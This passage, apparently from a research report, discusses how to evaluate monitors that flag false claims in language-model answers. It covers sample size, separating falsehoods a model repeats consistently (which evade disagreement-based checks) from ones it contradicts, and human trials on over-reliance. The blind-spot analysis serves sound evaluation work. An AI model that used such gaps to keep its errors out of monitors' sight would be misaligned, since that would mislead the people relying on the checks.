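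The study's precision depends more on the number of false claims than on the total number of claims. With 100 falsehoods, an estimate that the monitor flags 70% of them has a margin of error of 9 percentage points. In the example with independent flags, the monitor's 10-point lead over length would have a 95% confidence interval of −3 to 23 points. With 400 falsehoods, the interval would be about 3 to 17 points, enough to show a real difference.

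To find 400 falsehoods, researchers would have to label about 4,000 claims if 10% are false and 40,000 if 1% are. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid for three annotators, this would cost $30,000 or $300,000. Researchers could spend less by labelling every claim that any signal flags and a random sample of the others, then weighting the results. They would need more claims if errors cluster within answers, as they often do.

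Small tests can also miss a useful signal. Hussain and Kantarcioglu held out about 100 of their 500 RAGTruth responses for testing. With so few responses, a detector that performs at chance could easily score between 0.38 and 0.62, so their results can't rule out a modest signal.

### Separate results for coherent falsehoods

A single overall detection rate could hide a monitor's failure to catch the errors that matter most. Suppose the model contradicts 60 of the 100 falsehoods when asked again, and the monitor flags 57 of them. The model repeats the other 40 consistently, and the monitor flags 13, which gives the 70% total in the worked case. If a newer model repeats 80 of every 100 falsehoods consistently, and the monitor's detection rate for each kind stays the same, it will catch only 19 + 26 = 45%. This is a realistic worry, because disagreement exposed few of Claude 4 Opus's faulty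 tasks in the study by Valentin and colleagues.

Researchers should use a new set of answers, including answers to reworded questions, to separate the two kinds of falsehood. If they reused the monitor's samples, the split would partly repeat the monitor's results.

Few studies make such distinctions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23% distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate the two, but only four said their own work did. The review also found that most papers recommending external knowledge as a remedy had never tested whether different wording or settings would remove the error.

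### A trial with people

A monitor that ranks claims well could still lead readers to miss more falsehoods if they assume unflagged text is safe and check it less carefully. Suppose readers working alone catch 40 of 100 falsehoods, so 60 get through. With a monitor, they catch 90% of the flagged falsehoods but only 10% of the unflagged ones. If the monitor flags 70 falsehoods, 34 get through. If it flags 45, 54 get through. If it flags only 30, 66 get through, which is more than the 60 that get through without a monitor.

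A randomised trial could directly measure whether a monitor adds value. Researchers would assign people to work with no flags, with the monitor's flags, or with the same number of flags based on answer length. Everyone would have the same texts, search tools and time. Comparing the two flagged groups would show whether the monitor's choice of claims matters or whether any flags would make people more careful.

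The main outcome should be the number of false claims left in the finished work. Researchers should also count the true claims that people remove and the unflagged falsehoods that people in each group accept. If people with the monitor accept more unflagged falsehoods, that would show that they had come to treat the absence of a flag as a sign of accuracy. People's behaviour can provide further evidence of over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people working with a model whose answers had plausible misinformation inserted. Those who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the step of understanding the task.

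Researchers have run parts of this trial. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes an experiment in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT suggestions, which either had no errors or contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The physicians who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. Researchers who plant errors know exactly how many there are, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own.

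*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared people answering medical questions with and without displays of a model's uncertainty. They were right 65.7% of the time with no display, 64.8% with uncertainty shown for individual tokens, 64.6% with it shown for relations between pieces of information, and 61.7% with it shown for the whole output. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the model's estimates may have been overconfident and the questions too hard for participants to check.

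Warnings helped much more in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025). When the model's output contained a low level of hallucination, people who saw warnings tailored to the output answered 89% of questions correctly, while people who saw no warning answered 64% correctly. At a high level of hallucination, the figures were 81% and 56%. Both groups answered every question correctly when the output contained no hallucinations. General disclaimers seem to do less. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) reported that such a warning failed in a randomised trial.

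Inconsistency may also make people more careful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. The researchers suggest automatically detecting and highlighting inconsistencies. For answers that are wrong but consistent, they recommend other measures, such as encouraging people to check sources.

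A label can influence people even if it carries little information. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a sample chatbot conversation, with or without an indicator of confidence or sources. The indicators slightly changed how much people trusted the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect ones 3.63. In a separate interview, one user took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Users might also assume that an answer has been checked if a monitor doesn't flag it.

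False alarms could also do harm. In a randomised experiment with 2,159 participants, automated fact-checks sometimes made people doubt true headlines, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*.

These experiments show that warnings can change what people do, but none of them gave people a coherence monitor's flags on a model's ordinary output and counted the falsehoods left in their finished work. Whether such flags would reduce errors remains untested.

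### Uses other than factual accuracy

A monitor that fails to detect falsehoods might still be useful for catching inconsistencies, so each use needs its own measure of success. If a contract gives two delivery dates, it needs correcting whichever date the parties intended. If a company's chatbot tells one customer that a refund takes five days and another that it takes ten, the inconsistency is a problem in itself.

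| Use | Outcome that would show it works |
|---|---|
| Editing long documents | Fewer contradictions in the finished text after the same editing time |
| Keeping a chatbot's answers consistent | Fewer customers who get conflicting answers to the same question |
| Deciding when to search for more evidence | More right answers than from the same number of searches triggered at random or by token probability |
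| Choosing between forecasters | Better Brier scores for the chosen forecasters once the outcomes are known |
| Noticing problems after a model update | Earlier detection of faults than from user complaints or routine tests |

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) proposes something close to the third use. The researchers trained a detector on token probabilities from answers to general questions, and it could often identify when a model had answered from documents with too little information. A system could then search further. The detector wouldn't have to identify any false claim, because the new search would supply the evidence.
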